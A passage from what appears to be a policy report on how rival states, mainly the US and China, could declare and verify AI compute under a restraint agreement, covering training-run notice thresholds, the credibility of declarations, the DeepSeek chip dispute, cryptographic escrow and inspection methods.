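- whether the run creates a new model or continues an old one, with the reference number of any earlier notice;
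- a contact who can answer questions while the run is under way.

The developer should update the notice if the run moves into a higher band, and close it when the run ends. If a developer cancels a run without closing the notice, the rival may keep believing for months that a large model is coming.

### Three domestic laws that could serve as partial models

Drafters can borrow from laws that already require companies to report on large models or training runs. Under these laws, companies report to their own regulators or the public, and none requires anyone to inform a rival state.

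| Rule | Threshold | What companies report | Who receives it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP in the original Act | Models that have crossed or will cross the threshold, within two weeks | European Commission | In force |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10²⁶ | Planned and current training, and large computing clusters | Federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
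| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Safety information at release, risks from internal use, serious incidents | The public and a state emergency office | In force |

The EU rule comes closest to the kind of notification rivals would need. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP matches or exceeds the most advanced models. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the duty to notify extends to the planning stage, because developers allocate compute in advance and can foresee crossing the threshold.

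The duty took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office gained powers to enforce it a year later, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The EU amended the Act in May 2026, so anyone borrowing the clause should take the threshold from the amended text. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, describes the amendment as a response to problems such as missing technical standards. Kumar and Manning point out that the Act would not apply to a model that a company trains and offers only in China.

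The executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 came closer to combining the two instruments. It required companies to report to the federal government any planned training above 10²⁶ FLOP, and the location and capacity of any computing cluster with a peak speed above 10²⁰ FLOP per second, which is the combined peak speed of the 100,000 chips in the example above. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, so the United States would need a new legal basis before it could promise China such information.

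California's law covers more kinds of risk but does not require companies to announce training runs. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training such a model, but its first public report is not due until it releases the model. Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. This is a useful precedent for reporting on models that a company uses only internally, although the summary need not state how much compute the company used.

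California keeps those summaries confidential. It also lets officials pass incident reports to the federal government, but tells them to strongly consider trade secrets and national security first. A restraint agreement would need clearer authority to send companies' information abroad, and stronger penalties. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). Epoch AI cites reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, or $1 million about every half hour.

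The California approach is spreading within the United States. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) note in a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law that it has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that California has followed Connecticut and Virginia in setting up a system of state-recognised AI auditors. But the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Only the federal government could conclude an agreement with China, and it would have to impose on companies the kind of duties it has resisted when states imposed them.

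### When the threshold stops tracking danger

Better training methods can bring a dangerous capability below a fixed declaration threshold, a problem Daley raised about compute limits. Suppose efficiency triples every year. A capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 3.3 × 10²⁵ in a year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two. If the threshold stayed at 10²⁶, a developer could by then train a model that would take almost 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP today, without telling anyone. The rival would see no notices and feel reassured when it had more reason to worry.

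Drafters have several remedies, and each fails in a different way.

| Remedy | What it improves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the threshold on a schedule | Follows expected gains in efficiency | Nobody outside the laboratories knows the true rate |
| Tie the threshold to the largest known run | Keeps the number of notices steady | Ignores efficiency, and relies on knowing the largest run |
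| Review the threshold regularly | Can respond to surprises | Rivals may not agree on a change |
| Count more kinds of compute | Covers distillation and reinforcement learning | Leads to disputes over accounting |
| Use capability tests | Measures what rivals actually fear | Gives results only after training, and reveals progress |
| Make large developers report smaller runs too | Catches efficient runs at the best laboratories | Misses a new or hidden developer |

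The best-supported way to control the workload is to tie the threshold to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning forecast that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of that run would catch a median of 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028. That would suit a regulator with limited staff, but the rule would work badly during a pause. If the agreement prevents larger runs, the threshold stays fixed while better methods make the models below it more and more capable. Outside a pause, the threshold would rise with the largest run, even if the level of capability that rivals fear did not.

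Capability tests avoid the problem of efficiency because they measure the model instead of the training that produced it. They cannot replace advance notice, because a model has to exist before anyone can test it. Ding's work on warnings suggests that sharing the scores might also persuade a rival to speed up. The tests are more useful for triggering a review of the threshold. If a model trained below the threshold passes an agreed test, the two governments know that the threshold is too high and can lower it without exchanging detailed scores.

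Regular reviews have to allow for both raising and lowering a threshold. Erben and colleagues suggest two reviews a year. They observe that better methods are a reason to lower a threshold, while limited staff and society's growing ability to cope with a given capability are reasons to raise it. California's Department of Technology has to recommend updates to the state's definitions only once a year, starting by January 2027. In the example, efficiency would triple between one review and the next. Rivals may also deadlock over the threshold, because the side with more efficient methods benefits from a high one.

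The agreement should therefore not depend on a successful review. It could halve the threshold every six months unless both governments agree otherwise, so a deadlock would lead to earlier warning. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would fall to 2.5 × 10²⁴ after a year, which 100,000 chips could reach in about 17 hours. Many more companies would then have to file notices, including some that nobody fears. To limit the burden, the lower threshold could apply only to developers with access to perhaps 10,000 chips or more, while everyone else stayed at 10²⁵. A company with 2,000 chips would need about 36 days to reach 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 145 days to reach 10²⁵, so rivals would usually have more time to notice its training run.

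## Making a disclosure believable

A state can follow every drafting rule and still persuade nobody. A state that owns a million AI chips would declare a million, but so might a state that owns four million and is hiding three million of them. A rival learns something from the declaration only if it thinks the second state would probably have declared a different number.

Game theorists call a message "cheap talk" if it costs nothing to send and does not bind the sender. A costly signal is an action that would cost a deceptive or hostile sender more than an honest or peaceful one, so a rival can learn about a sender from whether it takes the action.

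### Cheap talk and costly signals

Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, study two governments that talk before deciding whether to buy new weapons. Each wants the other to stay unarmed, so each seems bound to send whichever message is most likely to calm the other, whatever its own plans. Neither would then learn anything from the other's message. Their historical example is the 1935 naval accord, which limited the German fleet to 35% of the size of Britain's. British leaders knew that they could not easily assess Hitler's strength but thought that trusting him was a chance worth taking, while he had no intention of respecting the treaties he signed.

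Talk can still help in their model. A fairly tough government, which mainly wants to match whatever its opponent does, gains by announcing that it is a hawk, because it then knows what to expect. The most peaceful and the most aggressive governments both claim to be doves. If governments that would arm in any case are rare enough, exchanging these messages can cut the chance of an arms race from certainty to almost zero. In *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay, 2013), governments are instead unsure about the situation itself, such as whether military technology favours the attacker. Talk then often fails to restore cooperation, even between governments that are each certain the other is trustworthy. Rivals in AI face a similar uncertainty, since nobody knows how decisive a small lead would be.

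The political scientist Andrew Kydd asked when actions could build trust that words could not. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) sets out his model with simple payoffs. Each of two states is either benign or hostile, and knows only its own type. If both cooperate, a benign state gets 2 and a hostile one gets 1. If only one competes, it gets 1 if benign and 2 if hostile, and the other loses 1. If both compete, both get 0. In a single encounter, a benign state should cooperate only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to be benign.

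Now suppose that it sees only a 20% chance. Kydd's solution is to play twice, with lower stakes the first time. Let *t* be the chance that the other state is benign, and α the size of the first round's stakes relative to the second's. With these payoffs, only benign states cooperate in the first round if

2*t* ≤ α ≤ 2*t* ÷ (1 − 2*t*)

When *t* is 20%, α has to lie between 0.4 and 0.67. If α is lower, the first round matters so little that a hostile state will cooperate in order to exploit its rival later, when more is at stake. If α is higher, even a benign state will not risk cooperating. Within the range, a state that cooperates shows that it is benign, and two such states can go on to cooperate later. Kydd proved that some suitable range exists however low trust is. But at *t* = 5% the range runs only from 0.10 to 0.11, and two governments that deeply distrust each other would be lucky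 to fall within it.

The signal works because sending it means giving up a chance to exploit a rival, which only a hostile state would want. A disclosure can therefore be risky without being persuasive. For example, publishing the addresses of data centres exposes honest and deceptive states to the same risk of attack. Leaving 500,000 chips idle for a year is better evidence of benign intent, unless the state might have three million more that nobody has counted.

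Kydd's main example of success is Mikhail Gorbachev, who announced in 1988 that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by half a million troops without asking for anything in return. The cut was reassuring because an expansionist leader would have wanted to keep those troops. Yoder and Haynes tested the theory on volunteers in a laboratory and found that middling stakes built the most trust, as Kydd predicted, but much less than his model implied. Many pairs of benign players competed even under the best conditions. Low initial trust also made cooperation harder, although in theory smaller first steps should have made up for it. A government should probably not expect one well-judged gesture to be enough to win a rival's trust.

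### What a declaration of one million chips is worth

Suppose a government thinks that its rival has 1, 2 or 4 million chips, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Its average estimate is

0.3 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.3 million

The rival declares 1 million. The government believes that a state with 1 million chips would certainly say so, and that half of states with more would falsely declare the same figure. The chance of hearing "1 million" from each kind of state is then 0.3, 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, which add up to 0.65. Dividing each by 0.65 gives the new probabilities, about 46%, 31% and 23%. The average estimate is now

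(0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.15 × 4) ÷ 0.65 = 2.0 million

So a declaration that was 1.3 million below the government's estimate has moved it by only 0.3 million.

Next, the rival allows a check that catches 80% of false declarations and never accuses an honest state. Its declaration passes. A false declaration had only a 20% chance of getting through, so the 0.2 shrinks to 0.04 and the 0.15 to 0.03, while the 0.3 stays as it was. They now add up to 0.37, and the average estimate is

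(0.3 × 1 + 0.04 × 2 + 0.03 × 4) ÷ 0.37 = 1.35 million

| True number of chips | Before the declaration | After the declaration | After it passes the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 30% | 46% | 81% |
| 2 million | 40% | 31% | 11% |
| 4 million | 30% | 23% | 8% |
| Average estimate | 2.3 million | 2.0 million | 1.35 million |

Without the check, the truth barely registers. Reassurance often requires some verification for this reason, even where there is no rule to enforce.

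Even a check that missed half of all false declarations would lower the estimate to about 1.7 million, a reduction twice as large as that from a declaration with no check. The prospect of a check can also deter lying. If it cut the proportion of liars among larger holders from a half to a tenth, the declaration would lower the estimate to 1.35 million before anyone carried out the check.

False alarms are more worrying for an honest state. Suppose the same check wrongly fails one honest declaration in ten. A state that has 1 million chips then runs a 10% risk of raising its rival's estimate to 2.7 million, which is worse than if it had said nothing. Before it agrees to a check, it has good reason to ask how often the method fails honest declarations, and to insist on a chance to explain discrepancies before anyone announces a result.

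### The Biological Weapons Convention

Biological arms control is a long-running example of declarations that nobody could check. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans states from developing or stockpiling biological weapons but provides for no routine inspections. In 1986 its members agreed to send each other annual reports, called confidence-building measures, on matters such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease.

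The Soviet Union submitted reports while it was running the largest biological weapons programme in the world, much of it inside a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. A country with an innocent research programme would have listed laboratories too, so readers could not tell from the reports whether the Soviet work was innocent. Western governments learned far more from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in 1989. American and British experts visited several of the sites in 1991. Their hosts restricted what they could see, but the visitors still left convinced that the work was for weapons. In 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme.

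Many other members didn't report at all. For most of the system's history, fewer than half filed in any given year. This weakened even the honest reports, because a missing report could mean a secret programme or merely an overworked ministry, and a state with something to hide attracted little attention by staying silent. Compute declarations would have the same problem if filing were optional. It would help if a small group of states all filed on the same day and agreed on a procedure for questioning any that didn't.

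### DeepSeek's figures

DeepSeek's published figures seem to have been true, but many prominent people rejected them. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) stated that the company had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 made for the Chinese market. The training took 2.788 million chip-hours, which came to $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. The report added that this figure excluded the cost of earlier research and experiments.

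Few people outside the field noticed until January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that roughly matched OpenAI's o1. Alexandr Wang, then head of the American data company Scale AI, told CNBC he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, which it could not mention because of American export controls. Fortune (2025) reported that Elon Musk replied "Obviously". In a more careful estimate, *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) said they believed DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. They put the cost of its servers at about $1.6 billion. DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that had created it. NSDPI (2025), a policy institute at the University of Virginia, called the reports of 50,000 chips unsubstantiated.

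These claims mostly did not contradict DeepSeek's, because the company had described one training run and its critics were describing everything it owned. A developer with 50,000 chips could easily use 4% of them for a two-month run. Patel and colleagues objected that the $6 million figure covered only a narrow part of the model's cost, but DeepSeek had said much the same.

The figures for the run have held up well. DeepSeek had published the model, so outsiders knew that V3 used 37 billion of its adjustable numbers for each word fragment. Epoch AI multiplied this by the 14.8 trillion fragments of training data, and by the usual six operations per number per fragment, to get about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The declared chips could have done that in the declared time while running at only 23% of their peak speed. Epoch AI thought the run looked expensive, if anything. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws,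 and Economics* (2025) used general scaling rules to predict 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the reported 2.8 million. Both calculations rely on details that DeepSeek supplied, and Epoch AI had to take the amount of training data on trust. They show that DeepSeek's account is consistent and plausible, but fall a little short of proving it.

In September 2025 DeepSeek disclosed that turning V3 into R1 had cost $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Epoch AI had guessed about $1 million for that step. DeepSeek also acknowledged that it owned A100s, an older type of chip, and had used them for preparatory work. A Reuters report carried by CTV News called this the first such admission, although the Virginia institute had already cited a 2024 conference paper describing a cluster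 of 10,000 A100s.

The total number of chips is still in dispute. American officials told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had obtained "large volumes" of H100s after the export controls took effect, while Nvidia said that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published by Unemployment Labs in November 2026, recovered traces of the numbers that a model starts with before training and used them to identify which generation of chip had produced them. Six models that DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies had released since April 2026 matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States restricts from export to China. Earlier models from the same companies matched Hopper chips. The fingerprint suggests that Blackwell chips also did the training, but does not prove it. It also cannot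 settle the 2025 dispute, because the H800 and the H100 are both Hopper chips.

So the sceptics were probably wrong about the training run, and may have been right that DeepSeek had more chips than it discussed. Their suspicion was reasonable, because a company with banned chips would have had good reason not to mention them. DeepSeek's silence about H100s was therefore no evidence that it had none. In the calculation above, the sceptics' view corresponds to assuming that nearly every larger holder would lie. The November findings will probably make American officials more likely to distrust the next Chinese declaration in the same way, even if it is complete.

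DeepSeek also gave a figure for one run, while its critics cared more about its total resources. A government in the same position would do better to publish both figures and say what each leaves out. It might also show them to its rival in private first. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) presents a model in which conciliatory messages that require a sacrifice from the sender make a conflict less likely to start. But if a failed attempt might leak and leave a public record, conflicts that do start last longer. Officials who have publicly called a declaration a lie will find it hard to accept it later.

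### Ways to add credibility without giving much away

A state that wants its figures believed can open a few sites, bring in an auditor, point to data it does not control, or seal a full declaration and reveal it in stages.

| Method | What the rival learns | What the state exposes | Readiness for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited visits | Whether the declared chips are at the sites visited | The layout and equipment of those sites | Ready now for counting chips |
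| Third-party audit | The auditor's conclusion | Records, to the auditor or its software | Usable now for commercial secrets, but not for state secrets |
| Power use and chip sales | A rough estimate of total compute | Little that is new | In use now, but imprecise |
| Sealed declaration | That the figures have not changed, then the details of one site at a time | Only what it opens | Ready now for lists of sites, years away for records of computation |

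**Invited visits.** Counting chips needs no new technology, but a visit proves little if the host picks the building. New START dealt with this by letting the inspectors choose. A state acting alone has no treaty partner to choose for it. The *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, suggests using publicly available random numbers instead. A country that promised to limit its deployed missiles could let these numbers select which silos to show empty to satellites. Similarly, a government with 40 data centres could number them and announce that next Friday's public random number will decide which three it opens to foreign visitors. This would test the sites on the list but would not reveal any that the government had left off.

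Agreeing to a visit may itself be a signal, since a government that expects an enemy to attack will not usually let that enemy inspect its sites. Wheeler, Baker and Considine argue in *Trust or verification?* (2016) that the superpowers' acceptance of verification in their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles was an act of trust, because each made itself vulnerable to the other.

**Third-party audit.** An auditor can examine records that a rival must not see and publish only a conclusion. Software can do part of this work. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined. All the participants could inspect a piece of code before it ran on private data from more than one of them, and none had to reveal their data to the others. Such schemes rely on confidential computing, a feature of recent AI chips that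 hides data while the chip processes it.

Harack thinks the approach could work at scale today for commercial models. But the chips' designers did not build confidential computing to withstand a great power, and it might be foolhardy to rely on it to protect state secrets from the United States or China. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, also expect that states will be able to get round verification hardware until much more research is done. Choosing an auditor would be politically difficult too, because Beijing is unlikely to regard a British institute as neutral, and Washington is unlikely to see a Chinese one as neutral. The two would have to agree on an auditor or send a joint team.

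**Power use.** Outside evidence is useful because it does not come from the state making the declaration. Harack and colleagues think states can already broadly track each other's investments in compute and electricity without permission. OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 worked out at roughly 1.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent. At that rate, one million H100 equivalents need 1.1 gigawatts and four million need about 4.5. If a rival can find only 1.5 gigawatts of suitable supply, it has good reason to stop worrying about four million chips. But it cannot tell 1 million from 1.3 million, because older chips need more power for the same work and data centres do other things besides AI. Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images and open-source information as supplements to stronger methods.

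Sales records are more exact but miss chips that change hands illegally or stay abroad. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. One nominally Singaporean company, Megaspeed, bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent out to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. An American analyst who relied on official sales to China would count little more than half of the total. If China honestly declared the rest, its figure would look too high to that analyst, and China would also be admitting that chips had been smuggled.

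**Sealed declarations.** A state may be willing to declare its sites honestly but afraid to hand over a list of targets. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) addresses this problem for North Korea. The United States wanted North Korea to declare all its nuclear sites at the start of talks, but North Korea had reason to fear an attack if it did so and the talks collapsed.

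Their solution uses a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters called its hash. Nobody can feasibly work back from the hash to the file, or find two different files with the same hash. A state can therefore publish the hash today and the file next year, and anyone can then recompute the hash to check whether the state has changed even one word.

Hashing the whole declaration at once would force the state to reveal all of it or none of it. So the state hashes the entry for each site separately, then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until one hash remains. It publishes that final hash, which depends on every entry. To reveal one site later, it discloses the entry and one neighbouring hash from each round of pairing. The rival can then recompute the final hash and confirm that the entry was in the original declaration,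 without learning about any other site.

Philippe and colleagues' scheme has an entry for each of 151,200 grid points, about a mile apart, across North Korea. They expect only 100 to 200 sites, so most entries record that nothing is there. Each entry contains a secret random number, because otherwise the Americans could hash the words "no site" and look for matches. An entry can also have an inner seal, so that North Korea could first reveal what kind of site it is and wait until shortly before a visit to reveal the number of warheads.

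The empty entries let the Americans test whether the declaration is complete. If they suspect a particular valley, they name its coordinates, and North Korea has to open that entry. If the entry lists a site, inspectors can visit when the talks reach that stage. If the entry is empty, North Korea has to accept a special inspection. North Korea cannot add a site after learning that the Americans have found it, so it has a reason to declare everything at the start. The drawback for the Americans is that each challenge reveals something about what their intelligence services have seen.

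Glaser and Philippe (2017), in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*, had earlier proposed the idea for warhead stocks, which most states are reluctant to declare. Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, add zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. With one, a state could show that the chips in its sealed entries add up to 400,000 without opening any of them. The proof would cover only what the state had written down. The seal prevents the state from changing its entries later, but someone still has to visit the sites to check whether the entries were true.

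A government could seal a list of data centres now, using standard hash functions. Keeping the list current would take more effort than in the North Korean case, because companies install and move chips all the time, while the North Korean plan includes a promise not to move weapons between sites. Philippe and colleagues suggest signing a new declaration each period and including the hash of the previous one, which would commit the state to its whole history. If a state did this monthly, a rival that later discovered 100,000 undeclared chips could look back through the declarations to see when the false entries began.

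Sealing a record of what the chips computed is much harder, because the rival has to trust the equipment that makes the record. Harack proposes hardware that seals a record of each computation as it runs, and a neutral data centre, overseen by both sides, where they could later check the records against the rules. Neither exists yet in a form secure enough for rival states. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computations today, but probably could after five years of serious effort.

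## Inspecting for cheating

Inspectors looking for cheating have to check that declared sites are doing what the state declared, and search for sites and activities that the state left out. Nuclear inspectors have the same two jobs. Under non-proliferation treaties, as *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains, states declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is. International inspectors then measure the material, check the layout of declared facilities and keep watch over them. These checks can show that a declaration is correct, but not that it is complete. Iraq passed such inspections in the 1980s while running a secret weapons programme, partly at the complex that the inspectors visited.

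For AI, Baker and colleagues divide both checking declared work and ruling out undeclared work into two tasks. To check declared work, inspectors have to confirm that models came from the computations the state described, and that they have the properties the rule requires, such as an acceptable score on a safety test. To rule out undeclared work, inspectors have to account for all the computing at known data centres, because a state can declare a data centre without declaring every training run inside it. They also have to look for hidden data centres and large scattered collections of chips.

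### What a clean inspection is worth

Suppose a government sees a 10% chance that its rival has a secret project. Inspectors would find such a project 70% of the time in the places they cover, and would never accuse an honest state. If they cover every site and find nothing, the chance falls to

(0.1 × 0.3) ÷ (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9) = 3.2%

Now suppose that they can visit only declared sites, and that 80% of cheats would put the project somewhere else. They would then catch only 0.2 × 0.7 = 14% of secret projects, and a clean result would lower the chance to

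(0.1 × 0.86) ÷ (0.1 × 0.86 + 0.9) = 8.7%

| What inspectors can do | Share of secret projects they would find | Fear after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| Search declared sites, finding 70% of projects there | 14% | 8.7% |
| Search declared sites and never miss a project there | 20% | 8.2% |
| Search declared sites as in the first row, and find half of the projects elsewhere | 54% | 4.9% |
| Search every site, finding 70% of projects | 70% | 3.2% |

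Perfecting the inspection of declared sites would barely reduce the remaining fear here, while even a mediocre search elsewhere would nearly halve it. That difference could decide whether a pause survives. In the earlier example of a two-year pause, a government that believed it was behind would hold back only while it put the chance of its rival racing below about 9%, so an estimate of 8.7% is just low enough. If its initial estimate had been 11% instead of 10%, the same clean result would have lowered it only to 9.6%, and the government would have raced.

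### Following the chips

To catch cheating elsewhere, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret buildings. A hidden data centre may be hard to detect, and developers are getting better at training one model across many sites, so a search for a single enormous building could miss the project. But all the chips come through a narrow supply chain. Inspectors would use declarations, visits and factory records to establish where the chips are on one date, and then keep them under watch.

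Inspectors can then check completeness partly by bookkeeping. If suppliers' records show that 420,000 chips entered a country, and inspectors find 400,000 working chips and proof that 10,000 have been scrapped, another 10,000 are missing. At the speed assumed in earlier examples, those could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days. Today's records are far from accounting for every chip. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips make up almost half of China's AI compute, so establishing a starting count would probably take a lot of work.

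Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. Chips that report their own location would allow inspectors to visit less often, but these chips need better protection against tampering.

Checking what the chips are doing is harder. Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting, in which a data centre keeps a register of every job and inspectors test whether it is accurate, perhaps by re-running a random sample of jobs and comparing the results. The operator must then show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. Suppose inspectors can account for 97% of the time of 100,000 chips. The remaining 3% is equivalent to 3,000 chips working continuously, which could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about ten days, 10²⁵ in three months and 10²⁶ in two years and eight months. The same inspection could therefore be good enough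 for an agreement with a high limit on training compute but useless for one with a low limit.

Re-running a job exposes the code and data behind it, so Scher and Thiergart want a data centre that both sides trust not to leak, which they say would be hard to achieve. A less intrusive option is to limit how much data can pass in and out of a group of chips. During training, chips constantly exchange updates to the model's internal numbers, whereas a model answering questions in text mostly just receives and sends words. They give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and a very slow connection to everything else. The group could serve customers but could not contribute efficiently to a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access but would not have to read any code, and the equipment would need only minor changes.

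Other designs rely on recording the traffic between chips. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes recording the traffic with taps on the network cables. Examiners would later test samples of it in a facility with no outside connection. Neither government would need to trust a chip made by the other. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) specifies a gateway that would stop a data centre from secretly sending out the results of undisclosed work through the tapped cables. The gateway would use passive splitters in the optical fibres and let the two sides generate random numbers jointly. In April 2026 it was still a specification, with a cost estimate for a demonstration device that nobody had yet built.

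### People, intelligence and challenge inspections

Baker and colleagues count six main ways to catch a violation, which they call layers. Three are technical and three depend on people.

| Layer | What it contributes | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Records of what each chip did | Some features are common, but not secure enough against a hostile state |
| Taps on the network between chips | Traffic to compare with declared work | Needs development and testing |
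| Sensors outside the chips, such as power meters | A total to compare with the declared jobs | Needs development and testing |
| Whistleblower programmes | Tips about any kind of violation, including hidden sites | Could start now |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between accounts | Could start now |
| National intelligence | Evidence that the inspected state did not choose to provide | In use now |

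Baker and colleagues think each technical layer could eventually verify compliance by itself. The methods that depend on people are available sooner and can reveal undeclared sites, but nobody knows how well they would work. The effectiveness of a whistleblower programme depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. If each participant in a secret project had an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, a project with 200 participants would have an 87% chance of exposure that year, and one with 20 participants an 18% chance. As AI takes over more of the research, projects will need fewer people, which will make this protection weaker.

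Combining detection methods helps most when they fail for different reasons. Three methods that each catch 40% of violations would together catch 78% if their failures were unrelated. If all three depended on the same compromised records, they might catch no more than one would alone.

A challenge inspection lets a state follow up on what the other methods find. If a whistleblower names a warehouse, or a satellite shows a new power line leading to one, the suspicious government can demand to see inside at short notice. A refusal is also evidence of cheating, though honest states sometimes refuse to protect unrelated secrets. Suppose half of all cheating states would refuse a particular request, and so would 5% of honest states. A refusal would then raise the probability that a state is cheating from 10% to 53%, which would justify a second request or a different kind of access but would hardly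 justify a military strike.

The American think tank Institute for Progress recommends that the United States build a fully verifiable data centre, fund research into verification and have its intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor foreign compute without permission. The intelligence work could go ahead without an agreement and would help search for undeclared sites. The data centre would show whether the technical layers work in practice. More than 1,300 computer scientists have signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop verification tools, according to Fudenberg and Koh.

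### Finding out in time

Inspectors also have to find a violation early enough for somebody to respond. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leader and a follower that have both paused, with the follower six months behind. If the follower secretly resumes, it advances through its own research and by absorbing ideas from the leader. There is less to absorb as the gap closes, so the follower slows down. In the simplest version of the model, it draws level after

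*T* = ln(1 + *u*) ÷ δ

months, where δ is the share of the remaining gap that absorbed ideas close each month, and *u* is the ratio of absorbed progress to the follower's own research at the start. If δ is 13% and *u* is 3.9, catching up takes about 12 months, twice the original lag.

Gan's full model adds growth in compute, which doubles every six months, even during the pause. Neither country's AI improves while both comply, but a follower that cheats later has more chips to use. The time it needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 after one year and 5.74 after two. If inspectors took ten months to discover a secret advance that began on the first day of the pause, the leader would have two months to respond. If the advance began a year into the pause, the follower would have overtaken the leader more than a month before inspectors discovered it.

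Gan then works out when both governments would pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating. In the example, a country scores 2.5 if both hold back, 1 if both race, and 3.2 if it advances secretly and nobody responds in time. A cheat who is caught in time ends up in a race and scores 1. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely detection reaches

(3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1) = 32%

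As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep that chance at 32%, and faster monitoring costs more. Neither government will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from restraint compared with racing. In the example, the necessary monitoring becomes too expensive when the catch-up time drops below 6.89 months, 18.9 months into the pause. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation can last until month 31.8.

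| Cost of monitoring | Leader can restart at once | Leader needs one month to restart | Leader needs two months to restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the baseline | Month 31.8 | Month 30.6 | Month 25.4 |
| Baseline | Month 18.9 | Month 14.8 | Month 10.9 |
| Twice the baseline | Never | Never | Never |

These dates are illustrative, not forecasts of how long a treaty would last. Gan chose the scores and the monitoring costs, and took the follower's lag and initial catch-up time from a scenario. The dates change a great deal with the inputs. If the follower had as much compute as the leader and were still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and at the baseline cost no agreement could begin. The model also leaves out the security risk of letting inspectors in, which might make governments less willing to pay for monitoring. The direction of the result is more dependable than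 the dates, because a growing stock of chips gives inspectors less time.

A 32% chance of detection is also much less than many governments would want. It deters a rival that weighs gains and losses as the model assumes, but a rival that cheats anyway succeeds 68% of the time. At the start of the pause, the most monitoring that both countries would pay for gives about a 49% chance of catching a cheat in time. Gan finds that an agreement could last longer if it also required both sides to do the same safety research and verified that they did it. The research would make restraint safer and therefore more valuable, which moves the baseline date from month 18.9 to month 25.5.

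Inspectors who see only released models may detect cheating months late. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a long lag before deployment hides progress and makes mutual restraint harder to sustain. In their theoretical model, safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and a disaster becomes possible when the most capable AI gets ahead of it. Firms can restrain each other by moving no faster than safety does. If safety advances at half the firms' top speed and deployment takes six months, a firm that starts racing will have a lead worth three months of full-speed development before anyone notices. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, in which case inspectors would need to know about unreleased models as well as chips.

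### Two complete designs

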